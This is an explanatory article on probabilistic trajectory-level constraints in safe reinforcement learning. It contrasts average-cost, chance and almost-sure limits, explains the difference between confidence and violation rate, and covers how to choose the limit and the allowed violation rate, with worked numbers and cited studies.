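# Probabilistic trajectory-level constraints in safe reinforcement learning

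## What a limit on each trajectory asks for

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that grades the result. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm within bounds. An engineer can limit the average harm over many runs, or limit how often a single run may exceed a set level of harm. For example, at most one run in twenty may end with a flat battery. This second kind of limit is a probabilistic trajectory-level constraint.

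### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode starts in a random state. At each step, the agent draws an action from its policy, and the next state is drawn according to the transition rule. The sequence of states and actions up to the end of the episode is a trajectory. Running the same policy twice will usually give two different trajectories, so anything computed from a trajectory is a random quantity, with an average, a spread and a tail.

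Each step carries a reward and, in the safe version, also a cost. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car: energy consumption is the cost, and the sum of it must stay below what the battery holds until the car reaches a charger. Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s. The trajectory cost is then

C = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

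where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 100 enters the total as only 0.37. Theorists like discounting because it keeps the total finite when a run has no end: if no single step costs more than 1, C can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). For the car it is a poor fit, since energy drawn late in the trip drains the battery just as much as energy drawn early. Anyone reading a limit on C should check which sum it applies to.

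### From the average to every run

The expected-cost constraint is E[C] ≤ threshold, where E[C] is the average of C over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations. The chance constraint is

P(C > d) ≤ α.

Here d is the limit, the largest trajectory cost that does not count as a violation. The left-hand side is the violation rate, and α is the largest violation rate allowed. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of trajectories must have a cost of d or less.

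Chance constraints come in two common forms. One limits accumulated cost, as with the battery. Lu and Yi (2026) study this form with discounting in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. The other requires the agent to stay within a safe set of states. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write it as a lower bound on the probability that every state of the trajectory lies in the set, and give collision avoidance as the typical case. The same formula covers the second form if d = 0 and C is 1 for a trajectory that ever leaves the set and 0 otherwise, so one step outside the set counts as much as a hundred.

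Limiting the probability that a failure ever occurs during a trajectory is a much stronger demand than limiting it separately at each step, as some constraints do. If an agent has a 1% chance of a collision at every step, independently, then over 100 steps it has a 63% chance of at least one. Judging the whole trajectory can also catch faults that no single state reveals. For this reason, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, label trajectories rather than states as safe or unsafe. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over some stretch exceeds a set limit.

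Mestres and colleagues write both constraints as a bound on the expectation of some function of the trajectory. This works for the violation rate because, when C is 0 or 1, the rate is the average of C. The constraints differ in which function they use. One uses a sum of step costs, which splits into contributions from the steps, and the other uses a yes-or-no result for the whole run, which does not split this way.

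Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, to show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Keeping that expected number below α therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but it can also rule out policies that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a robot enters unsafe states in 2% of its runs and stays there for ten steps each time. Its violation rate is 0.02, below α = 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, four times the limit. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) argue for constraining the probability itself, and derive theoretical bounds to support their claim that this gives a better trade-off between reward and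 safety than the cumulative constraint.

The strictest chance constraint sets α = 0, which gives the almost-sure constraint P(C ≤ d) = 1. Trajectories may then break the limit only with probability zero. Wachi and colleagues survey seven formulations, several of which are almost-sure constraints, some on the accumulated cost and some on the cost of each step. They warn that the stricter constraint usually lowers the reward. Sometimes no policy can meet it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics, which gives every region of the state space a positive probability of containing the next state. No policy can then keep the state inside a bounded set with probability one, so a designer who wants a bound on single runs has to choose an α above zero.

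The chance constraint sits between the other two in how closely it governs individual runs. The expected-cost constraint lets a run exceed the limit if other runs compensate, the chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding it, and the almost-sure constraint forbids exceeding it. An almost-sure limit of d implies both P(C > d) ≤ α and E[C] ≤ d, but the chance constraint does not limit the average, so it is not always stricter than the expected-cost constraint. For example, a policy with zero cost in 96% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining 4% satisfies P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05, but its average cost is 40, which exceeds the limit of 25.

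An average constraint can also amount to a limit on every trajectory, if its threshold is the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the constraint hard in this case, where the threshold is usually zero. They call it soft when the threshold is higher, because some trajectories may then exceed it while others fall below it. If costs cannot be negative, they can average zero only if practically every trajectory has zero cost.

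### Origins

Chance constraints predate modern reinforcement learning. Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning over time under uncertainty ("programming" is an older word for optimisation). They sought a sequence of decision rules that respond to random events, which is close to what is now called a policy. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described the method as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits", and looked for conditions under which a planner can replace the random problem with a deterministic one. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) restricted the probability that several random conditions all hold together. The requirement that a trajectory never leave the safe set is a joint constraint of this kind, with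 one condition for each time step.

The other source is the constrained Markov decision process, an MDP with added costs and thresholds, for which Wachi and colleagues cite Altman's 1999 book. Expected-cost constraints became common in this setting largely because they are easy to compute with. As Lu and Yi explain, an MDP with a known transition rule and expected-cost constraints reduces to a linear program, which has reliable solvers. Chance constraints remove this linear structure, and the set of policies that satisfy them is generally not convex, so a mixture of two acceptable policies may not correspond to an acceptable one.

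The available software reflects this imbalance. In 2024 Wachi and colleagues found that the widely used open-source libraries mostly implemented algorithms for the expected-cost constraint and for the almost-sure constraint on accumulated cost. They listed four representative methods for the joint chance constraint, only one of which had public code from its authors. An engineer who uses a standard library is therefore likely to get an expected-cost or an almost-sure constraint, the two ends of the range.

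### The share and the confidence

Two different probabilities enter any claim that a policy meets a chance constraint, and authors use the phrase "with high probability" for both.

The first is the share of trajectories that stay within the limit. The policy, the environment and the distribution of starting states determine this share, even if nobody tests the policy or knows the value. The required share is 1 − α.

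The second, the confidence δ, describes the strength of the evidence. A tester can run a policy only a finite number of times, and the sample may make the policy look safer than it is. A policy that breaks the limit in one run out of ten will still produce twenty clean runs in a row about 12% of the time. The confidence is the probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the test procedure does not pass a policy whose violation rate exceeds α. At 99% confidence, such a policy has at most a 1% chance of passing. More test runs can raise the confidence, but lowering the violation rate requires changing the policy.

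Confidence in this sense is a property of the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular policy that passed is compliant. That probability also depends on how many of the policies tested were non-compliant.

The guarantee also covers only the randomness of sampling. Vignola and colleagues make this point about scenario optimisation, a technique that samples possible circumstances and enforces the constraint on each of them. With high confidence over the sampled scenarios, the resulting decision has a small probability of violating the constraint under the distribution that produced them. If the true dynamics did not come from that distribution, neither the confidence level nor the violation probability applies to them. Prashant and Easwaran state a similar condition as an assumption, which they call trivial: the trajectories sampled in training must be representative of those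 in deployment. The assumption is mathematically simple, but it may be the least secure step in the argument for a robot that leaves the laboratory.

Four kinds of claim are possible, because the quantity can be an average or a share, and the author can either report an estimate of it or claim a bound on it with a stated confidence.

| | Merely estimated | Claimed with a stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
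| **Average** | "Over 200 test runs the cost averaged 21, below the threshold of 25." | "The average cost is at most 25, and the test that shows it has 99% confidence." |
| **Share** | "Of 200 test runs, 192 stayed under the limit, which is 96%." | "At least 95% of runs stay under the limit, and the test that shows it has 99% confidence." |

A policy with a violation rate of 5% will have eight or fewer violations in 200 runs about a third of the time. So 192 good runs out of 200, or 96%, support with only about 67% confidence the claim that at least 95% of the policy's runs are good.

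Readers most often misread a bound on average cost that holds with a stated confidence, because it resembles a guarantee about individual runs. The main safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the *expected* cost stays below the threshold in every training episode. This can easily be taken to mean that nearly all runs are safe, but they state explicitly that it is no guarantee about every realised trajectory. Their experiments, which estimate the expected cost from a finite number of evaluation runs, support a weaker claim still. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, refer to the share of trajectories that are safe when they define a safe policy as one that keeps the trajectory in a safe set "with high probability".

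Lu and Yi prove the strongest kind of claim, that for a finite MDP, given enough samples and a planner that meets their conditions, their algorithm returns, with a stated probability, a policy whose violation rate is within the allowed limit. Mestres and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that is still changing. If the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with high probability every later policy's violation rate exceeds the allowed rate by at most a margin that depends on the number of runs and the bias of the estimates. Their bound on the chance of failure grows with each update, so a 0.01% chance per update adds up to 1% over 100 updates. They acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone do not meet all the assumptions of the theory, so the stated confidence does not apply to the hardware.

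### Symbols

The letter δ is the most confusing in this literature because its meaning changes from paper to paper. Mestres and colleagues use it for the allowed violation rate, as do Lu and Yi. Prashant and Easwaran use it for the confidence, and Vignola and colleagues use it for the chance that the guarantee fails. In constraints written as P(C ≤ d) ≥ δ, it is the required share. Other letters also vary in meaning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses η for the required share, while Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez use η for the limit on cost.

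| Work | Share or violation rate | Confidence or chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mestres and colleagues | δ, allowed violation rate | δ̄, chance of failure per update |
| Lu and Yi | δ, allowed violation rate | ζ, chance of failure |
| Prashant and Easwaran | ε₁ and ε₂, bounds on the violation rate | δ, confidence |
| Vignola and colleagues | none; the constraint is on the average | 2δ, chance of failure |
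| Gu and colleagues | η, required share | none |
| Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez | ε, allowed violation rate | none |

A reader can usually tell what the number beside a probability means by checking what is random. If the trajectory is random and the policy is fixed, the number is a share of trajectories or a violation rate. If the randomness is in the data used to choose or test the policy, the number concerns confidence.

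From here on, d is the limit on the cost of one trajectory, α is the allowed violation rate, 1 − α is the required share of trajectories within the limit, and δ is the confidence, even where a source uses different letters. For example, Lu and Yi's δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01 become α = 0.05 and δ = 0.99 in this notation.

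## Why a limit on average cost does not control how often the limit is broken

Two hypothetical policies perform the same task. Policy A has a cost of 10 in 90% of its runs and 60 in the other 10%, for an average of 15. Policy B has a cost of 20 in every run. An engineer who caps the average cost at 18 will accept A and reject B, while one who allows at most 5% of runs to have a cost above 25 will do the reverse.

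| | Average cost | Share of runs above 25 | Average at most 18 | At most 5% of runs above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 15 | 10% | accept | reject |
| **Policy B** | 20 | 0% | reject | accept |

Changing the threshold on average cost does not help. B breaks the limit less often than A, but its average cost is 20 and A's is 15, so any threshold that accepts B also accepts A.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same point with a car that can reach its goal by two paths. Path 1 has the lower average cost, but its cost distribution has a longer right tail, so its total cost is more likely to exceed 10. Path 1 is the better choice under a constraint on the average, but if a cost above 10 represents a catastrophe, the car should take path 2. The paper calls the violation rate the "outage probability".

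The same problem arises in training. Many algorithms handle an expected-cost constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the estimated average is above the threshold and falls while it is below. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this update depends only on the gap between the average and the threshold, so two policies with the same average receive the same correction, however differently their costs are spread. If the threshold is 18, policy A's average is 3 below it, so the algorithm will reduce the weight on cost even though one run in ten costs 60.

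### The gap in trained agents

Tetteh and Fleming also measured how trained agents' costs were distributed across episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and recorded the mean cost and the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, which is the CVaR of the worst tenth.

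On the navigation task PointGoal1, policies trained with CPO, a standard algorithm for expected-cost constraints, had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another navigation task, PointPush1, a standard Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 8 and a worst tenth averaging 76. That tenth contributes 7.6 to the mean, so the other episodes had almost no cost. These policies look very much like policy A.

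Neither figure shows how often the limit was broken, since ten episodes average 76 if each has a cost of 76 or if one has a cost of 760 and the rest have none. The policies were also poor at their tasks. CPO had a return of 2.9 on PointGoal1, where the best methods reached about 25, and the Lagrangian method had a return of roughly zero on PointPush1. The high-return policies on PointGoal1 had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they also violated the average constraint and are not evidence of a gap between the two constraints. The measurements show that a training run can end with an average cost within the limit and very high costs in the tail, but they are less informative about how often this happens to policies worth deploying.

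### Making the average strict enough

An average constraint can guarantee the chance constraint if its threshold is low enough. Suppose costs are never negative and a policy exceeds the limit d in a share p of its runs. Those runs alone contribute at least p × d to the average, so

P(C > d) ≤ E[C] / d.

This is Markov's inequality. If the average is at most αd, the violation rate is at most α.

This threshold is very conservative. With d = 25 and α = 0.05, it is 1.25. Policy A, with an average cost of 15, correctly fails. Policy B also fails because its average cost is 20, sixteen times the threshold, even though it never breaks the limit.

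If the designer knows only the average cost, even a better inequality could not justify a threshold noticeably higher than 1.25. A policy that incurs a cost slightly above 25 in slightly more than 5% of its runs and zero in the rest violates the chance constraint, but its average cost is barely above 1.25, so the higher threshold would allow it.

A high enough average can also prove that a policy violates the chance constraint, if the cost of a run has an upper limit. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and each step costs at most 1. A policy that meets the constraint keeps at least 95% of its runs at 25 or below, and the others cost at most 1,000 each, so its average is at most 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 73.75. An average of 1.25 or less therefore proves compliance, an average above 73.75 proves violation, and an average between the two proves neither.

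The locomotion tasks of Tetteh and Fleming have this form, because a simulated body incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it moves too fast. If we ignore sampling error and pool each method's training runs, a mean cost of 308 on the HalfCheetah task proves that one Lagrangian method violates the constraint at α = 0.05. A mean of 0.9 on the Ant task proves that Tetteh and Fleming's own controller satisfies it. Another Lagrangian method had a mean of 7.5 on the Hopper task, which is consistent with either compliance or violation.

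Targets well above Markov's threshold may still work in practice. Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian agents on the two locomotion tasks with the most severe tails, using average targets below the true budget. The worst tenth of the resulting policies' episodes stayed within the budget, and reward did not collapse. They ran this comparison with a single random seed. Markov's inequality does not predict the result, which depends on the cost distributions those agents happened to produce, so a designer would have to check it for each new task.

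### Counting unsafe time steps

Where the requirement is to stay in a safe set, the usual conversion starts from the number of unsafe steps. A trajectory from time 0 to time T visits T + 1 states. Let U be the number of those states that lie outside the set. The bound that Wachi and colleagues obtain from Boole's inequality, often called the union bound, is then

P(U ≥ 1) ≤ E[U].

This is Markov's inequality again, with one unsafe step as the smallest possible violation. Keeping E[U] at or below α is therefore enough. Since the average share of safe steps is 1 − E[U]/(T + 1), the same condition reads

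average share of safe time steps ≥ 1 − α/(T + 1).

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proved the result in this form and trained policies with it in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. For 1,000 steps and α = 0.05, the required share of safe steps is 0.99995, which allows one unsafe step in 20,000, or one unsafe step per twenty runs.

Such a severe condition is computationally convenient because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it if the agent receives a small bonus for each safe step. Training directly on the probability of a fully safe run requires a separate gradient formula, which Chen and colleagues have derived.

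Requiring 95% of steps to be safe on average does not ensure that 95% of runs are safe. With 1,000 steps per run, it permits an average of 50 unsafe steps per run. A robot that leaves the safe set for one step in every run meets the requirement with a safe share of 0.999, even though 100% of its runs contain a violation. Paternain and colleagues note that this condition, without a stricter threshold, is necessary but not sufficient for safety. It is necessary because if at least 95% of a policy's runs are safe at every step, those runs alone bring the average share of safe steps to at least 0.95.

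The tightened condition guarantees safety, but many safe policies fail it. For example, the robot described earlier spends ten steps outside the safe set in 2% of its runs, so it fails with an average of 0.2 unsafe steps. A second robot that spends one step outside the set in 20% of its runs has the same average but ten times the violation rate. The averages are equal because they count unsafe steps regardless of how those steps are spread across runs.

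The discrepancy disappears if a run can incur a cost only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves this for a process in which the agent passes through an unsafe state that has a cost at most once, then stays in an unsafe state that has none.

If a run incurs a cost of 1 at its first violation and no cost otherwise, the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation, so the average constraint and the chance constraint coincide. This suits tasks where a violation, such as a crash, ends the run. If the run continues after a violation, a designer can still charge only the first unsafe step, but the cost then depends on the run's history as well as the current state.

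### What discounting does to the guarantee

Most algorithms discount later steps, which weakens the conversion. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which Paternain and colleagues used in their navigation experiment, an unsafe step at time 100 has a weight of only 0.006 in the sum. An agent can therefore satisfy a discounted constraint while taking large risks late in the run.

For tasks with no fixed end, Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a time T₀ that the designer chooses. Every step up to T₀ has a weight of at least γ^T₀, so keeping the discounted expected number of unsafe steps at or below αγ^T₀ keeps the probability of any unsafe step up to T₀ at or below α. With γ = 0.95, T₀ = 100 and α = 0.05, αγ^T₀ is about 0.0003.

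For a fixed horizon, Mestres and colleagues assign a cost of 1 − α/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −α/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected discounted total cost to be at most zero. Without discounting, this is exactly the union-bound condition. With discounting, they can guarantee only that the violation rate is at most ακ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps t = 0 to T.

The humanoid robot's episodes last 500 steps. With α = 0.05, a discount factor of 0.999 gives κ ≈ 1.3 and guarantees a violation rate of at most 6.5%. A factor of 0.99 gives κ ≈ 30 and raises the bound to 150%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance α/(T + 1) by κ restores the original guarantee, but with a discount factor of 0.99, this makes an already severe constraint about thirty times stricter.

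Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained their robots with a limit on average cost. The yes-or-no constraint on the whole run tended to stall learning, and they suggest this may be because its signal is so sparse. They also smoothed the cost so that a safe state close to the boundary earns less credit than one well inside. The robots were safer in their experiments than expected from the theoretical bounds.

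### The reward lost

The tightened average form excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint, and the best of those may earn more reward. Chen and colleagues put a ceiling on the loss. Let R_chance be the highest expected reward under the chance constraint and R_avg the highest under the tightened condition on safe steps. Then

R_avg ≤ R_chance ≤ R_avg + λ · αT/(T + 1),

where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the average-form problem. It measures how fast the best achievable reward would rise if the designer relaxed the required share of safe steps slightly.

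The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the tightened condition also meets the chance constraint. For the right-hand inequality, every policy that meets the chance constraint has a safe share of at least 1 − α, so relaxing the required share from 1 − α/(T + 1) to 1 − α would admit all of them. This relaxation has size αT/(T + 1). Each further bit of relaxation adds no more reward than the one before, so the total gain is at most λαT/(T + 1). For example, if λ = 100, α = 0.05 and T = 20, the average form loses at most 4.8 units of reward.

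This is an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may be zero. For long runs the bound is close to λα. Chen and colleagues caution that λ itself depends on α, so a small α does not necessarily make the choice of constraint unimportant. Where safety is hard to achieve, λ is large and the bound may be too high to be useful. At α = 0 the two problems are identical.

The proof also assumes a universal policy class, meaning that its parameters can be set to reproduce any possible policy exactly. A real neural network can only approximate such a class, so the upper bound gains an error term that shrinks as the network becomes more expressive.

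Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off between safety and return on a simulated agent that crosses a 10-by-10 square to a goal. In the first experiment, the agent had a horizon of T = 20 and five obstacles to avoid. They added a safety bonus to the training objective, either for each safe step or for a fully safe run, and trained policies with bonuses of different sizes. They then ran each policy for 500 episodes from random safe starting points and plotted its average return against its share of safe episodes. With both kinds of bonus, safer policies had lower returns. At the same level of safety, the bonus for fully safe runs generally gave the higher return. Returns stayed below the theoretical ceiling, often well below it, and the ceiling fell as the safety level rose.

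The second experiment had a horizon of T = 100, one round obstacle in the middle and a much simpler policy. The bonus for fully safe runs again did better, but this time the ceiling did not drop noticeably at higher safety levels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker policy class. That class has only 16 main parameters and is far from universal, so the theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, though the agreement between them is encouraging.

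The other comparisons are harder to interpret. In a lunar landing task, the craft had to stay below a set speed throughout at least 95% of landings. Over ten training runs with 200 test landings each, the share of safe landings was 84.3% with no constraint, 89.0% with the average form, and 93.3% and 95.3% with two versions of training on the chance constraint. A policy that met the tightened average condition would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, so the 89.0% reflects a looser threshold or incomplete training, not the caution that the theorem describes.

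On CarGoal1, a benchmark task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the chance-constrained method had a return of 14.62, compared with 7.85 for the average form, and a safety score of 99.06%, compared with 89.38%. The average form's safety score has a standard deviation of 29.81 points over ten training runs. Nine runs at about 99% and one at zero would produce almost exactly that mean and spread, so a single failed run may account for most of the difference in safety. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so it is hard to attribute the differences in results to the constraint alone. The navigation experiments are better evidence because the two forms differ little there except in the safety term.

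### When the average is the right requirement

An average limit suits harm that adds up across runs when no single run is critical. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an expected budget as natural for fuel and total exposure. Suppose a delivery company makes 10,000 trips and the cost is the fuel it buys. Policy A will use about 150,000 units in total, with a standard deviation of 1,500 if the trips are independent, and policy B will use 200,000. The company should choose A because the expensive trips matter only for what they add to the total bill. A chance constraint would make the company pay a third more to avoid those trips.

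Even when costs add up within a run, a low cost in one run may not make up for a high cost in another. In the electric-car example of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, energy use accumulates over a trip, but charge left over from one trip does not help a car that runs out on another. A limit on average energy use is appropriate if the concern is the electricity bill, but preventing the car from being stranded calls for a limit on each trip.

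An operator who cares about both the average cost and how often a trip exceeds 25 can limit both. A policy with a cost of 10 in 96% of trips and 60 in the other 4% has an average cost of 12, which is within the average limit of 18. Its cost exceeds 25 in 4% of trips, which satisfies the chance constraint.

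## Choosing the limit, the allowed violation rate and the confidence

To write the requirement P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05, an operator must decide what counts as cost, where a run starts and stops, what limit to set on the cost of a run (here 25), and what fraction of runs may exceed it (here one in twenty). Anyone testing the requirement must also choose a confidence level. The later choices depend on the earlier ones, so it helps to start with what counts as a violation.

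### The event

If harm builds up gradually, as battery drain does, the natural event to constrain is an accumulated cost above d. If a single occurrence does the damage, as a collision does, it is any unsafe step in the run. A limit of 3 on accumulated collisions would allow a car to hit three things on every trip, and checking for unsafe steps would miss a flat battery because no single step drains it.

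Wachi and colleagues describe constraints whose threshold changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. A designer can turn such a constraint into a yes-or-no event by setting C to 1 if the car ever exceeds the current speed limit.

Safety can also be a matter of degree. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) describes a trajectory cost equal to 1 minus the product of the steps' probabilities of being safe. One clearly unsafe step brings the cost of the whole run close to 1. Long runs can also have a high cost even if each step is very likely to be safe. For example, 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a cost of 0.63.

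The designer must then decide whether to discount costs. Unless late harm matters less than early harm, the requirement should use the plain sum, even if the training algorithm discounts. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, the limit d is 25 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that is unsafe for the first 29 steps breaks the limit, but one that is safe for 300 steps and unsafe for the next 700 complies because its discounted cost is only 4.9.

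### Where a trajectory begins and ends

In a simulator, a trajectory is usually one episode. In deployment, it might be a delivery trip, a work session or a task that a user gives to an agent. The same policy has a different violation rate for each, because risk accumulates with each step. If each step has an independent 0.001 chance of a violation, the violation rate is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 86% over 2,000.

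The violation rate depends on how the unsafe steps are spread across runs, as with the two robots compared earlier. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe and the steps may not be independent, the violation rate could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, so a per-step figure cannot replace a measurement on whole runs.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of runs. If a robot has a 5% chance of breaking its limit on each trip, independently of the other trips, it will break the limit at least once in 40% of ten-trip shifts.

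When runs vary in length, a policy can look safer by ending them early. In the benchmark's walking task, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that falls early has little time to enter the forbidden region. Aviation handles varying durations by stating risk per flight hour. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the magazine Vertical, defends this unit by arguing that exposure time relates best to people's lives. A designer who keeps a limit per run should fix the horizon and say how to count runs that stop early.

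### The limit

The limit d is easiest to defend when it comes from a physical or legal bound, such as a battery's capacity or a road's speed limit, because the justification for such a bound does not depend on what the agent can do.

Liu, Luo and colleagues tried basing limits on traffic rules and driving advice in their highway benchmark, which uses recordings of German motorways, but gave this up. They first considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are close to the legal limits in most countries. But the recorded stretches had no speed limit, and in many scenarios the car was already over the proposed limit before the agent acted. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, the larger of which matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The agent was given the rule but kept driving off the road to maintain the gap.

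The chosen limits are a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres, which is two-thirds of a second at the average speed of about 30 metres per second. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark, which needs constraints that agents can satisfy but would break if nothing enforced them. In a real car, the minimum gap should not be reduced because an agent cannot keep it. The agent needs more training or an easier road. The speed problem can be fixed by defining the starting states so that no run begins above the limit.

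The limit and the allowed violation rate can also come from records of the system being replaced. If 95% of trips by human drivers use at most 22 units of energy, then setting d = 22 and α = 0.05 requires the new controller to exceed 22 units no more often than the drivers did. This choice is easy to explain to the people affected, but it carries over the old system's faults and covers only recorded costs.

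### Limits inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write the limit down, but experts respect it when they act. Drivers keep a larger gap in rain without knowing a formula for it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such limits from recorded behaviour. The basic method, as Liu and colleagues describe it in their survey, first trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible. If the agent takes a shortcut that the experts never take, the algorithm forbids the shortcut and trains the agent again, repeating this until the agent behaves like the experts. The method usually assumes that the reward is known, because otherwise a lower reward for the shortcut would explain the experts' behaviour just as well as a ban on it.

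A few demonstrations can be consistent with many different constraints. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user state how confident they want to be that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. For a minimum gap between cars, a stricter constraint means a larger gap. The method works as follows:

1. Each trajectory has an unknown feasibility score between 0 and 1. In their lane-change example, it is the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe.
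2. A neural network compares the trajectory with every expert demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a count for "feasible" and a fraction for "infeasible".
3. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It becomes narrower as the counts grow.
4. The algorithm takes a low quantile of this distribution as the score. At 90% confidence it uses the 10% quantile, which the true score exceeds with probability 0.9 under the distribution.
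5. It adjusts the network to make the expert demonstrations likely, which means giving low scores to high-reward trajectories that the experts avoided. It then trains a policy under the resulting constraint and returns to step 2.

If the comparisons give nine feasible counts and no infeasible ones, the Beta distribution has a mean of 0.91 but a 10% quantile of 0.79. With 99 feasible counts, the quantile rises to 0.98, so more evidence gives a looser constraint at the same confidence.

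This also provides a test for too few demonstrations. The user sets a reward that the final policy must reach. If the policy falls short, the user collects more demonstrations and reruns the algorithm, until the constraint is loose enough for the policy to reach the target. However, a policy can also fall short because training went badly or because the true constraint rules out the target reward. If the true constraint rules it out, more demonstrations will not help.

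Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two versions of the highway task, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% on every robot except a pendulum, where all the methods failed. Their method outperformed four others by a statistically significant margin in most comparisons. On the pendulum, its advantage in violation rate over two of the four was not significant in testing (p = 0.068 and 0.084).

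Experiments on a walking robot used a confidence of 80% and 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Using up to 20,000 demonstrations brought only a small further improvement. In tests with 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward. The researchers found that 70% to 80% was the best compromise on these tasks.

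Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as agreement with a confidence of 70%, but their confidence is about whether the inferred constraint is strict enough. A constraint that is always slightly too loose could also produce a violation rate below 30%. Their confidence is therefore neither 1 − α nor δ, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the policy will respect the true constraint. A designer who uses an inferred limit still has to choose α and δ and test the policy.

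The demonstrations for the robot tasks were also unusually clean, because they came from an agent trained on the true constraint and the experimenters kept only runs without violations. When Liu, Luo and colleagues put violations into 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, the learned policies broke the constraint more often as the share rose.

Inferred limits can also be too strict. In most of the grid worlds that Liu, Luo and colleagues tested, the algorithms forbade more squares than the true constraint did. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the same error on a map where water was forbidden. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither expert had happened to visit.

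Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that methods like that of Subramanian and colleagues still need the agent to explore during training, when it may violate the constraint it is trying to learn. Their alternative learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations and uses it to simulate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. If the experts passed up that reward, the behaviour was probably forbidden. They have tested the method only in simulation, and it depends on the experts having pursued the assumed reward. For now, inferred limits are best used as proposals for a person to check against a physical or legal bound.

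### The allowed violation rate

A value of α is hard to interpret without multiplying it by the number of runs. A million runs may contain 1,000 violations at α = 0.001 and 50,000 at α = 0.05.

The calculation can instead start from how much harm is tolerable. Suppose a company makes a million runs a year, will tolerate ten injuries a year, and expects one violation in fifty to injure someone. It can then allow 500 violations a year, so α = 0.0005. These figures are averages, and the count in any one year can differ. If the company chose α = 0.000001 to average one violation a year, it would have a 63% chance of at least one in a given year.

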